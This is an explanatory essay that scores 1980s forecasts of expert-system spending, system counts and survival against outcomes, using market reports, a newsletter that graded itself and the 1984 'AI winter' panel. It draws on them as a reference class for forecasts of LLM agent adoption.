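# Expert-system deployment forecasts, how they turned out, and what they imply for forecasts of LLM agent adoption

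## What expert systems and LLM agents are, and how a deployment forecast is scored

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field by applying the knowledge of human experts, usually written as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for chemistry and medicine. Companies adopted them in the 1980s, and enthusiasm faded around the end of that decade. An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over many steps, with software tools such as a web browser or a database. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it.

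Both technologies attracted deployment forecasts, which are claims about how widely, how deeply or how autonomously people would use them by a given date. The expert-system forecasts are old enough to check, so they could serve as a reference class for the newer ones, meaning a set of past cases for judging how a new forecast is likely to turn out. They also concerned practical use, as forecasts of LLM agent adoption do. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed histories of the field and articles from the time. He interpreted the somewhat mixed evidence as showing that the excitement of the early 1980s concerned narrow, commercially useful programs rather than machines with general human-level intelligence.

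### Four rules and a pump

Suppose a water company wants to help its night staff when a pump delivers too little water. The company's best fitter knows what to look for, and the fitter's knowledge goes into four rules (the example is invented):

1. If the motor is running and the flow at the outlet is low, then the fault is on the water side.
2. If the fault is on the water side and the pressure at the inlet is low, then something is restricting the inlet.
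3. If something is restricting the inlet and the filter is more than six months old, then the filter is clogged (certainty 0.8).
4. If the filter is clogged, then advise the operator to stop the pump and change the filter.

An expert system stores these rules, along with facts, in its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to draw conclusions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on a Stanford program that advised doctors about infections, describes two ways of doing this. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known data and applies whatever rules fit. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal and works back to the data it needs.

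The pump program, when run backwards, starts from the goal of finding advice. Only rule 4 ends in advice, and it requires the filter to be clogged. Rule 3 can establish that, but it requires the inlet to be restricted, so the engine checks rule 2 and then rule 1. No rule can determine whether the motor is running, so the question appears on the operator's screen. The operator answers that the motor is running, the outlet flow is low, the inlet pressure is low and the filter is nine months old. The engine can then apply rules 1 to 4 in order, and the program advises stopping the pump and changing the filter, with certainty 0.8. If the operator wants to know why, the program can print the rules it used.

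Real rules looked much like this. MIT lecture slides reproduce one from the Stanford program: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it belongs to a particular group of bacteria.

Now suppose somebody has shut a valve upstream. The operator gives the same four answers, so the program gives the same advice, which is now wrong because no rule mentions valves. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the current one, Senator (2026) calls this weakness brittleness and says that results at or beyond the edge of a program's knowledge were "unreliable at best". To fix the pump program, someone has to write a fifth rule.

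A knowledge engineer questioned the expert, turned the answers into rules and tried them on cases. At Stanford, a working prototype let the physicians see what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. The work continued after delivery. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from roughly 750 rules in its 1980 prototype to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years.

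The inference engine, question screen and printed explanations still work without the four pump rules. Software like this, with a reasoning program but an empty knowledge base, is called a shell and is used to build expert systems. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, traces the idea to EMYCIN, which was the Stanford program without its medical knowledge. A customer could fill a shell with rules about pumps or mortgages, but adding the knowledge was the expensive part. Senator gives this as the reason shells failed as a business, since buyers wanted products with the knowledge already inside. The expense of adding knowledge is also a reason to distrust shell sales as a measure of working systems.

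### What an agent does differently

An LLM agent could work on the same pump with only the instruction "find out why pump 3 is delivering so little water and get it fixed". The agent could query the sensor log, open the maintenance record, search the manufacturer's manual and file a work order, using the result of each step to choose the next. Nobody has written it rules about filters or valves, but it may well suggest that a valve is closed, because manuals and repair forums often mention closed valves.

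The basic difference is that people write an expert system's knowledge in by hand, whereas an agent's knowledge comes mostly from training on data. Senator describes a language model's knowledge as extensive and easy to access, but uncurated and possibly false in places. It is stored in a very large number of numerical weights that people can hardly inspect. The fitter could read rule 3 in the expert system and object to it, but an agent has no equivalent rule to read. The water company may therefore save on knowledge engineering but spend the savings on checking.

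The two categories can overlap. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a method where a language model drafts an expert system's knowledge base and a human expert then verifies the rules. The model does much of the knowledge engineer's job, but the finished product is still an expert system.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) use four tests instead of choosing one. A product must work with limited oversight, pursue a complex goal, act on its surroundings through tools, and handle a range of tasks. In practice, they look for at least three tool calls in a row without human direction and the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. The pump program fails the test of handling a range of tasks, as almost any expert system would. Expert systems were narrow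 by design, and Bobrow and colleagues attribute much of the programs' success to this.

Autonomy is how much a system decides or does before a person must approve. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale based on the user's role, which is operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), places chat-based agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that run a web browser at levels 4 to 5. It places business agents at levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in service. A forecast that "agents will act on their own" could therefore already be true of some product categories but not others.

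### From the laboratory to the clinic

Expert systems began at Stanford in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data. The medical work there followed in the early 1970s, and by the end of that decade researchers had built programs for glaucoma, mineral prospecting and computer configuration. Shadbolt counts six landmark systems from these years and notes that four never got past the prototype stage.

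Governments and companies put money into expert systems in the early 1980s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981, Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, and American companies began building systems for their own use. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned, as excitement neared its peak, that expectations might be too high. Much of what companies deployed was modest. The Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, whom Shadbolt quotes, said in 1987 that a typical British success was a fault-finding program with fewer than 100 rules that ran on a personal computer. Bundy had not expected such simple programs to solve so many commercial problems.

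Senator dates the AI winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Rule-based processing outlasted the companies that had sold it and became part of ordinary business software, including Oracle's databases. Few people would have called it an expert system there, so a count of expert systems in 1995 would have missed it.

Research meanwhile moved towards programs that learn from data. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then used the name for hospital products that advised on cancer treatment. These clinical systems of the 2010s relied heavily on statistical methods and text, so they resemble expert systems more in purpose than in how they were built. Advances in image recognition in 2012 and a new network design, the transformer, in 2017 led to today's language models. Agents are very recent. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 24 first appeared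 or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

### The parts of a deployment forecast

IEEE's reference page *Technology forecasting* defines technology forecasting as estimating a technology's capability, cost and diffusion over set periods. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another, and people most often confuse whether a technology exists with whether people use it. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked several hundred old predictions, illustrates the difference with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

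It helps to split deployment forecasts for expert systems and agents further, into six parts. Capability is what the technology can do under test. Spending is what buyers pay for it, and the number of systems is how many are in use. Survival is whether a system is still in use some years after it was deployed. The fifth part is autonomy. The sixth, institutional response, is what regulators, professions, unions and managers do about the technology.

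Adoption has both breadth and depth, so the number of systems needs to be paired with another measure. Breadth is the share of organisations that use a technology, and depth is how much of their work it does. For example, nine in ten insurers might own an underwriting program but use it for only one policy in fifty. Senator observes that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job, so even a program that worked well did little for overall productivity.

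Here is an invented forecast. In 1985 an analyst makes six predictions about expert systems that assess applications for insurance.

| Part | Prediction made in 1985 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Programs match senior underwriters on a fixed set of past cases by 1990 | They did so in 1989 | 1 year early |
| Spending | Insurers spend $200 million in 1990 | $160 million | Ratio 1.25 |
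| Number of systems | 1,000 in use in 1990 | 250 | Ratio 4 |
| Survival | 80% of the 1990 systems still in use in 1995 | 40% | Ratio 2 |
| Autonomy | Most insurers let programs issue routine policies unsigned by 1990 | Most did by 1997 | 7 years late |
| Institutional response | At least one state regulator bans unsigned policies by 1990 | None did; insurers' own managers insisted on signatures | Wrong |

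The forecast was very good on capability and spending, but four times too high on the number of systems. The two money-related rows together show that each system cost $640,000, not the expected $200,000. The analyst was also too optimistic about autonomy and too pessimistic about regulators. A critic who remembered only the unsigned policies would call the whole forecast hype, while an admirer could just as fairly point to the spending figure.

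### Scoring

The score for a quantity is the forecast ratio, which is the predicted value divided by the actual value. A ratio of 1 is exact, 9 is a ninefold overestimate, and 0.5 means the actual value was twice the prediction. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are errors of equal size in opposite directions, but an ordinary average gives more weight to the overestimate. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, weights the two errors equally.

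The score for an event forecast is its error in years, the actual year minus the predicted year, which is also the convention Mullins uses. A positive error means the event came later than predicted, so the forecaster was too optimistic about speed, and a negative error means the reverse. Mullins passes a forecast if the event arrives within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast may miss by three years. The 1985 analyst's five-year forecasts may miss by a year and a half, so the capability prediction passes and the autonomy prediction fails.

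The two scores are related. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, a forecast with ratio *R* is about *d* × log₂*R* years ahead of events. A large ratio can therefore mean an error of only a few years: if the number of systems doubles every two years, a forecast with a ratio of 4 is about four years early. The conversion holds only while growth lasts, because if growth stops too soon, the quantity never reaches the predicted level.

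Averaging forecast errors in years can mislead because it leaves out events that never arrived. Mullins's statistical sample had 58 forecasts that came from asking experts. Only 19 of them had an arrival date, and those 19 events came about six years earlier than predicted on average. This makes the experts look pessimistic, but the average excludes the other 39 forecasts. An unfulfilled forecast should therefore stay in the record as "at least so many years late".

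A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a quantity or definite event, and a fixed scope. Mullins's team had to write a dictionary to turn loose wording into dates. It defined "soon" as one to five years, but "in the future" was too vague to define. The team also excluded predictions that something "may" or "could" happen, since these can be true even if it never does. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that there would be a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The forecast lacked a quantity, and it came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

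Sceptics are no more careful. A 1984 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes in his earlier study, predicted that expert systems able to outperform human experts routinely would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". The prediction gave no number or date, so hardly any outcome could have refuted it, and it does not count as a correct forecast even though it sounds shrewd now.

Deployment forecasts are most often vague about scope, meaning which systems they count. Bobrow and colleagues ask whether a payroll program is an expert system, since it contains knowledge of tax and accounting, and they admit that the boundary is imprecise. A count that includes such programs will be much larger than one that doesn't. Even a strict count gives Bundy's 100-rule fault-finder the same weight as XCON. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30, partly by excluding products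 that only write code. If a forecaster used the wider definition and a checker used the narrower one, their figures for the same year could differ by a factor of three even if neither made a mistake. Scoring the forecast against a count that uses the forecaster's own definition avoids this problem. If no such count is available, the checker can compare growth rates instead of levels.

Even a clearly worded forecast can't be scored if nobody recorded the outcome. Mullins judged 761 of 769 forecasts specific enough to assess, but her team could establish what had happened for only 435 because they lacked time and reliable data. Whether a system stayed in use is especially likely to go unrecorded, because companies announce new systems but seldom announce that they have switched one off.

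Two further gaps limit what we can learn from even a well-scored forecast. Forecasters rarely stated their confidence, and as Muehlhauser points out, being right half the time is a poor record for someone who claimed 90% certainty but a fair one for someone who claimed 50%. Forecasts also seldom have a baseline, such as a continuation of the existing trend, to show whether they were hard to get right. Mullins tried to provide one by calculating that a random guess would pass her 30% test about 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find the comparison convincing.

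## Forecasts of spending on expert systems, 1983 to 1993

Spending forecasts are the easiest part of the expert-system record to score because market analysts usually gave a dollar figure and a year. In one of the first, the research firm International Resource Development (IRD) expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to rise from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years, with medicine among the fastest-growing uses. *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983) relays this forecast from a summary in the magazine *IEEE Computer*.

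The US Commerce Department later estimated, in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, that the world market for AI systems in 1993 was about $900 million. IRD's forecast of $8 billion was about nine times that estimate.

The error looks smaller as a yearly growth rate. A market that goes from *A* to *B* in *n* years grows by an average of (*B*/*A*)^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. IRD's forecast implied growth of (8,000/70)^(1/10) − 1, or 61% a year, while the actual market grew by (900/70)^(1/10) − 1, or 29% a year. IRD therefore overestimated the yearly growth multiple by 24% (1.61 instead of 1.29), which compounds to a factor of 9 over ten years. The market still grew thirteenfold in that decade, so it was correct in 1983 to expect AI to be a growth industry, even though IRD's revenue forecast was far too high.

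### Six forecasts compared

INPUT, a firm that sold market research to software companies, was more cautious. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) has spending growing by 50% a year, from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. The 1990 total consists of $455 million for expert-system applications, $230 million for shells and AI programming languages, and $200 million for programs that accept questions in ordinary English. (Another page gives $445 million for applications, but only $455 million makes the parts add up.)

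Other analysts' forecasts were much higher. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, found that 1986 projections for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. The figures Phillips collected for actual revenue averaged around $400 million. Phillips also cites a 1986 projection of $800 million for expert systems alone in 1990.

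The best-known failed forecast may be the "predicted $4 billion market" that Gill (1995) describes in *Early Expert-Systems*, a follow-up of early systems. The actual market was smaller by an order of magnitude, but the abstract does not give the forecaster or the target year. The target year was probably 1990, because a tenth of $4 billion is $400 million, which matches Phillips's figure for that year, and $4 billion falls within the range of the 1986 projections. IRD is an unlikely source, since a market growing at IRD's rate would have reached only $1.9 billion by 1990.

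| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRD, 1983, all AI | $8 billion in 1993 | $900 million worldwide, from the Commerce Department | 8.9 |
| INPUT, 1985, AI software and services | $885 million in 1990 | About $400 million, from Phillips | 2.2 |
| *Financial World*, 1986, all AI | $2 billion in 1990 | About $400 million, from Phillips | 5 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986, all AI | $12 billion in 1990 | About $400 million, from Phillips | 30 |
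| Unnamed, 1986, expert systems only | $800 million in 1990 | $350 million in North America in 1993, from the Commerce Department | 2.3 or more |
| Unnamed, undated, quoted by Gill | $4 billion | "Smaller by an order of magnitude" | About 10 |

All six forecasts were too high. The geometric mean of the first four ratios is about 7, but the typical forecast of the time was probably closer, because Phillips reports the ends of a range and people tend to keep quoting forecasts that failed badly.

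INPUT did better than simple extrapolation would have. It estimated that the market grew from $65 million in 1984 to $115 million in 1985, a rise of 77%. Five more years at that rate would have brought the market to about $2 billion, the same as *Financial World*'s figure. INPUT assumed slower growth and gave sound reasons: customers didn't understand what AI was, trained knowledge engineers were scarce, and a shell could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run it. It also warned that the cost of maintaining the rules might make some applications uneconomic. INPUT evidently still underestimated the effect of these obstacles, since its forecast was about twice the outcome.

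The early growth was also a poor guide to later demand. At a 2018 reunion of expert-system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen of the shell company Inference recalled sales of a million dollars a month almost as soon as the product shipped. Allen called this "an illusion", because the buyers were early adopters and federal money had distorted the companies' picture of the market. After trying the technology, those customers decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Any analyst who asked vendors about their business in 1984 or 1985, as INPUT did, would have heard about the first wave of orders.

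### What the forecasters counted

IRD's ratio of 9 compares two figures with different scopes. IRD forecast "revenue", which normally means sales, whereas the Commerce Department also counted systems that companies and the military built for themselves. These made up almost two-thirds of the American market. The department's breakdown of the 1993 market allows several other comparisons.

| What the 1993 figure covers | Amount | Ratio for a forecast of $8 billion |
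|---|---|---|
| All AI, worldwide, with in-house work | $900 million | 8.9 |
| All AI, North America, with in-house work | $600 million | 13 |
| Expert systems, North America, with in-house work | $350 million | 23 |
| All AI, North America, vendors' sales only | Just over $200 million | Just under 40 |
| Expert systems, North America, vendors' sales only | $150 million | 53 |

IRD's forecast covered all of AI, so it is unfair to judge it against the two rows for expert systems. Those rows matter for an investor who read "$8 billion" in 1983 and bought shares in a company selling expert-system shells in the United States, because that company's market was about $150 million.

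The Commerce Department defined AI as software, so its $900 million probably leaves out most of the computers that people bought to run it. In the early 1980s these included Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Counting hardware would bring actual spending closer to IRD's forecast. If customers in 1993 spent as much on hardware as on everything else, the forecast was 4.4 times actual spending. For it to be only twice actual spending, they would have had to spend $3.1 billion on hardware, more than three times the value of the software. That seems unlikely, because the Lisp machine makers had by then lost most of their market to ordinary computers. IRD's forecast was therefore several times too high on any reasonable count, though the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as nine times. The department concluded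 that the statistics on AI were too poor to support informed policy.

INPUT's ratio of 2.2 may understate how far its forecast overshot. The forecast left out robotics, vision, speech recognition and most specialised hardware, whereas Phillips's $400 million is a rough average of press figures for an industry that included the Lisp machine makers. Removing the hardware would lower the outcome and raise the ratio. However, by the Commerce Department's worldwide figure, which includes in-house work, the market reached INPUT's predicted $885 million three years late.

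Definitions changed further in the following decade. McKellar, in *Artificial intelligence*, cited the Commerce Department's $900 million alongside a new estimate from the Business Communication Company (BCC), which valued the worldwide AI market in 2002 at $11.9 billion. This could be used to argue that IRD was right about the market's size and only nine years early, since a market growing by 29% a year from 1993 would have passed $8 billion in about 2002.

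But BCC counted different things. Its five technologies were expert systems, neural networks, belief networks (which reason with probabilities), agents and decision support systems. Decision support systems, a broad label for software that helps managers analyse data, were not among the main AI tools in the Commerce Department's breakdown. INPUT had even advised AI vendors in 1985 to call their products "decision support", because customers found the AI vocabulary confusing. Growing from $900 million to $11.9 billion in nine years would also take 33% a year, yet BCC expected growth of only 12.2% a year from 2002 to 2007. Growth could have slowed suddenly, but a wider definition explains the jump more simply.

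The most extravagant forecast of the period came from Arthur D. Little. AP (1986) reported that "thinking" computers were a $250 million business in the United States and that Arthur D. Little expected this to reach $126 billion by 2005. That is growth of about 36% a year, far below IRD's 61% but sustained for two decades. Extending BCC's generous count at BCC's own growth rate gives a world market of about $17 billion in 2005. Arthur D. Little's forecast for the United States alone was more than seven times that.

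### A newsletter that graded itself

Paul Harmon edited a monthly newsletter for managers and developers of expert systems. In the first issue of 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), he reviewed the forecasts for 1989, which consisted of sales figures for each type of tool and eleven written predictions. He graded eight of the written predictions "right", one "mostly right" and two "wrong".

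The sales forecasts did less well. Harmon compared them with new estimates based on what vendors and customers had told the newsletter.

| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimate for 1989 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 1.6 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 | 1.7 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 | 1.1 |
| For one type of problem | 100 | 200 | More than 200 | Below 1 |

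These errors are much smaller than Arthur D. Little's, but Harmon was forecasting only one year ahead. Repeating the 1988 figures would have been more accurate for the first three rows. The Lisp forecast was also less accurate than it looks, because Harmon moved two products into that category during the year, which raised the 1989 count.

The forecast for mid-sized tools was too high partly because it started from an overestimate of the previous year's sales. When Harmon predicted sales of 7,000, the newsletter's estimate for 1988 was 4,500, so the prediction implied growth of 56%. Harmon later found that some of the 4,500 were European sales and cut the American figure to 3,500. Growth of 56% from that base would have given about 5,400, which is 1.2 times the outcome instead of 1.6, so the error in the 1988 figure accounts for more than half of the overshoot. Harmon noted that the newsletter's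 past figures had usually turned out "a little high" when better information arrived, so the 1989 estimates may be too high as well.

Harmon's revenue forecast was more accurate than the forecast of unit sales. Harmon expected mainframe tools to earn $25 million in 1989 and later estimated that they had earned about $22 million, so the forecast was only 1.1 times the estimate. Vendors sold far fewer tools than expected but earned about $93,000 on each, compared with the $62,500 implied by the forecast. The revenue figures alone would not have shown that the tools were reaching many fewer customers than Harmon had predicted.

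The written predictions scored better because most of them were easy to satisfy. Harmon predicted that several new specialised tools would appear, that consultants would do very well, and that researchers would stay interested in neural networks but few commercial applications would follow. None of these predictions included a number. The two predictions he marked wrong were more definite. He had predicted that impressive new tools for the Macintosh would raise the standard for small tools, and that a product called Nexpert Object would dominate the workstation market. Harmon admitted that the predictions had been "pretty general and rather conservative".

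Two of the "right" marks are doubtful. Harmon had predicted that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear in 1989", but the newsletter estimated that sales of Lisp tools rose from 900 to 970 and income from them from $20 million to $22.5 million. Harmon also marked as right a prediction that the overall market would grow slowly, while remarking that it had grown "a little faster than we expected". Yet the sales forecasts for the same year were that mid-sized tools would grow by more than half and mainframe tools would more than double, and Harmon conceded elsewhere in the issue that both had fallen short. A forecaster who predicts slow growth in words and fast growth in figures for the same market can usually claim to have been right about one of them.

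The newsletter's text gives income from mid-sized tools as $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989, but its summary table lists those amounts under 1989 and 1990. Total vendor income in 1989, including consulting, was therefore either about $105 million or about $113 million. The table also misprints the projected total for 1990 as $131.1 million, although its parts add up to $141.1 million. With the misprinted total, Harmon's forecast of growth for 1990 appears to be 25% instead of 35%.

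Harmon's table provides a check on one part of INPUT's forecast, the $230 million it expected to be spent on shells and AI languages in 1990. Harmon projected $108.5 million of income from tools that year, excluding languages, which would make INPUT's figure about twice too high, in line with the ratio for its whole forecast. But a rival firm, Ovum, had just published figures about twice as large as Harmon's, and by those INPUT was nearly right. Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences. That is plausible, because vendors often sold well below list price, but the two specialists' figures for the same market in the same year still differed by a factor of two. A ratio of 2 between forecast and reported spending in this period could therefore come from an error in the forecast or in the measurement.

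### Whether the winter was over

Harmon promised that the predictions for 1990 would be "more specific and less conservative". The first was that "the AI winter is over". Harmon argued that the weak vendors had gone or were failing, and that those with successful products would soon have some prosperous years. Harmon expected 1990 to be good and 1991 and 1992 to be better.

According to the Commerce Department, AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, an average of at least 15% a year, and by 1993 some 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree. But the companies that answered the department's survey made a profit as a group in only one year from 1989 to 1992. That year was 1990, so the first part of Harmon's prediction was right, but the better years didn't follow. Over the four years, the group lost about $11 million on revenue of $224 million. Four large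 publicly traded vendors that the department examined separately did far worse, losing $106 million on revenue of $473 million, or 22%, between 1988 and 1993.

Harmon saw correctly that customers wanted expert systems on the computers they already owned, and INPUT had given vendors the same advice in 1985, but neither foresaw how quickly companies would move away from those computers. The newsletter said that "mainframe tools triumphed" in 1989 and that any vendor without a credible mainframe product would soon play no significant role. The department attributed much of the surveyed companies' losses to the collapse of the mainframe business.

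The weeding-out of vendors also continued. Computerworld's *AI burnout* (1994) describes a shakedown in the AI market by 1993 and names Inference, Carnegie Group and Neuron Data among the survivors. Harmon had named four vendors, including Inference and Neuron Data, that were struggling to catch up with the two leaders, and expected only a couple of the four to succeed.

By 2018 Harmon had reached a harsher verdict. At the pioneers' reunion recorded by the Computer History Museum, he said that there had never been enough demand for large expert systems and that the idea of every company running several of them "hasn't panned out". Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, disagreed and blamed tools so complicated that customers switched most of the features off. If Lenat is right, simpler tools or better training could have produced the forecast market, only later than expected, whereas Harmon's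 explanation implies that the forecasts of the 1980s were wrong about how large the market would become as well as when. Vendors did sell simpler tools, including one for $249 that had sold some 60,000 copies by early 1990, but schools bought a large share of those and Harmon expected no growth in that part of the market. This favours Harmon's view but does not fully test Lenat's, because the $249 tool was still too difficult for non-programmers.

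### How the pessimists did

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of the 1984 "AI winter" panel, contains the most famous pessimistic scenario of the period. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case for 1989, five years ahead. The US military's Strategic Computing programme would collapse. Japan's Fifth Generation project would achieve nothing, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI.

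Parts of this came true. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987 and the end of Strategic Computing's new spending on AI to 1988, both within McDermott's five years. The Fifth Generation project's original goals faded in the 1990s, but the Japanese government started another ten-year computing programme. The prediction about startups failed. Phillips found that all four leading expert-system vendors still existed in some form in 1999, although many smaller firms had closed. Large companies also stayed interested; IBM, for example, was preparing a new expert-system tool in 1990. The Commerce Department estimated that the federal government spent about $150 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994.

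The scenario proved much too gloomy, but McDermott had told the audience that it was not very likely to happen, "nor even a milder version of it". What followed can fairly be called a milder version, so McDermott's own forecast was too optimistic.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the most accurate forecast. Ohlander set out four possibilities, from uninterrupted growth to the collapse McDermott described, and chose the second mildest: a shakeout among hardware makers and expert-system companies "in the not too distant future", with enough successes to keep interest alive and government funding continuing. The Lisp machine market collapsed three years later, expert-system vendors began to close at about the same time, and federal research money continued. Ohlander also thought that funding was likely to increase, but total AI research spending stayed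 just above $200 million a year from 1990. The lack of a date weakens the forecast somewhat, though it was specific about who would suffer and who would not.

Two other panellists expected something milder than a winter. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile. Shrinking is a fair description of the vendors' prospects, but the industry lost money in most years and so had not become less fragile. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the computer-configuration program XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI, because he expected them to learn what it could do. Vendors' revenue doubled after 1988, which supports his view, although many of the customers who learned what the software could do then built their systems without the vendors.

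Roger Schank of Yale was gloomier. He argued that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the field. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who would then cut research money. Phillips reports that DARPA did cut much of its AI spending in the late 1980s and that this hurt the vendors. However, the Commerce Department attributed the later pressure on defence research to shrinking military budgets and demands for results, and did not mention complaints from business. Schank was partly right about the cuts, but there is little sign that they happened the way he described.

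Some pessimists were right but too early. Phillips cites a newspaper article from February 1985 that reported that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists. By August the same newspaper listed AI among the areas most likely to grow fast, and investors were still buying AI companies' shares in 1986. Anyone who had stayed out of the market because of the first article would have missed at least a year of rising prices.

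In another report from the same year, INPUT (1985) hedged its own growth figures by recalling Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate a new invention and then undervalue it. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through this cycle but admitted that it could not tell how far along they were. The first half of that forecast was correct. But it gave no date, so a software company could not have used it to decide whether to hire or fire in 1986, and the company's managers would have had to rely on the $885 million figure.

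## How many systems companies expected to run, and how many lasted

Two large companies forecast how many expert systems they would have, a number that sales of shells don't show. Du Pont, the chemicals manufacturer, had 200 systems in about 1987 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. IBM had 50 and expected the number to double each year "for the next few years". Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported both forecasts, which came from the managers in charge of AI, Ed Mahler at Du Pont and Herb Schorr at IBM. Mahler attributed the growth to the software becoming affordable, with even the most sophisticated systems running on personal computers.

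Going from 200 to 2,000 in three years requires growth of 115% a year (10^(1/3) − 1). The two companies therefore expected similar growth rates from different starting points, and IBM would have had 400 systems by 1990.

No count of either company's systems in 1990 is available, so the ratio of actual to forecast systems can't be calculated for either. A national estimate suggests that Du Pont's target was ambitious. Early in 1990, Paul Harmon wrote in the newsletter from Cutter Information Corp. that several hundred mid-sized to large expert systems were in use, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. If "several thousand" meant 4,000, Du Pont would have owned half of the smaller systems had it met its target. Either Du Pont fell well short or, quite possibly, Harmon missed many of its systems. He relied on vendors and a small sample of users,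 who might never have heard of a program that one engineer wrote in a month for a single plant.

### *The Rise of the Expert Company*

Even Du Pont's starting figure is uncertain. The company was a leading case in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with Pamela McCorduck and H. Penny Nii. A journal published four reviews of the book together, and two of them, both in *Book Reviews*, give different figures. The first review quotes a Du Pont executive on "the seventy expert systems in routine use", while the third puts the number at over 200. The 70 may be an older count, or the other 130 or more may have been finished programs that hardly anyone ran. If the second explanation is right, the forecast of 2,000 systems "running" started from a figure nearly three times the number in routine use.

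According to the executive, a typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. The third review puts the total return at about $10 million over four years. At $100,000 per system per year, that equals 100 years of use, an average of six months for each of the 200 systems. If all these figures are right, most of the systems were very new, and nobody at Du Pont could have known how long they would last.

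The book itself predicted that companies and nations that automated their expertise would gain a significant advantage over those that didn't. As evidence, it cited more than twenty companies, some of which had raised productivity tenfold. The prediction has no date and no measure of advantage, so it can't be scored. A fair test would track those companies and matched rivals that didn't use expert systems.

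The book could not supply that comparison because it contained only successes. Feigenbaum told a British computing newspaper that he and his coauthors had wanted negative stories but could find none. The first reviewer, who worked for one of the companies in the book, doubted that failures were so scarce and mentioned that some of that company's prototypes had never scaled up or found a profitable use. The second reviewer thought that for every system dealing with a real problem, many were "at best demonstrators".

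Feigenbaum returned to the subject in 1994, after chairing a panel that compared Japan with the United States. According to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*, thousands of expert systems were by then in routine use worldwide. The Japanese housebuilder Sekisui Heim had invested about $3.5 million in the technology and estimated that it saved $8 million a year. But Feigenbaum described the American applications as "good but getting worse". That fits poorly with the book's prediction, because tenfold gains at well-known companies should have led their American competitors to copy them quickly.

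### Outside analysts and the "second wave"

Consultants to computing managers were sometimes more careful than the companies. Chang and Melamud (1983), writing for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, called expert systems a new technique "still at a primitive state of development" and forecast that they would not revolutionise data processing within five years. The forecast was correct, and a survey of British companies later in the decade still found no evidence of an imminent revolution.

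Four years later, the same consultancy was more enthusiastic. The first chapter of its new report (Butler Cox, 1987) called expert systems "an opportunity for business now" and set out what managers should do at once to benefit. The vendors' losses began that year, but this doesn't prove the advice wrong. The report was advising users, and a company could get good results from an expert system even if the firm that sold it the shell went bankrupt.

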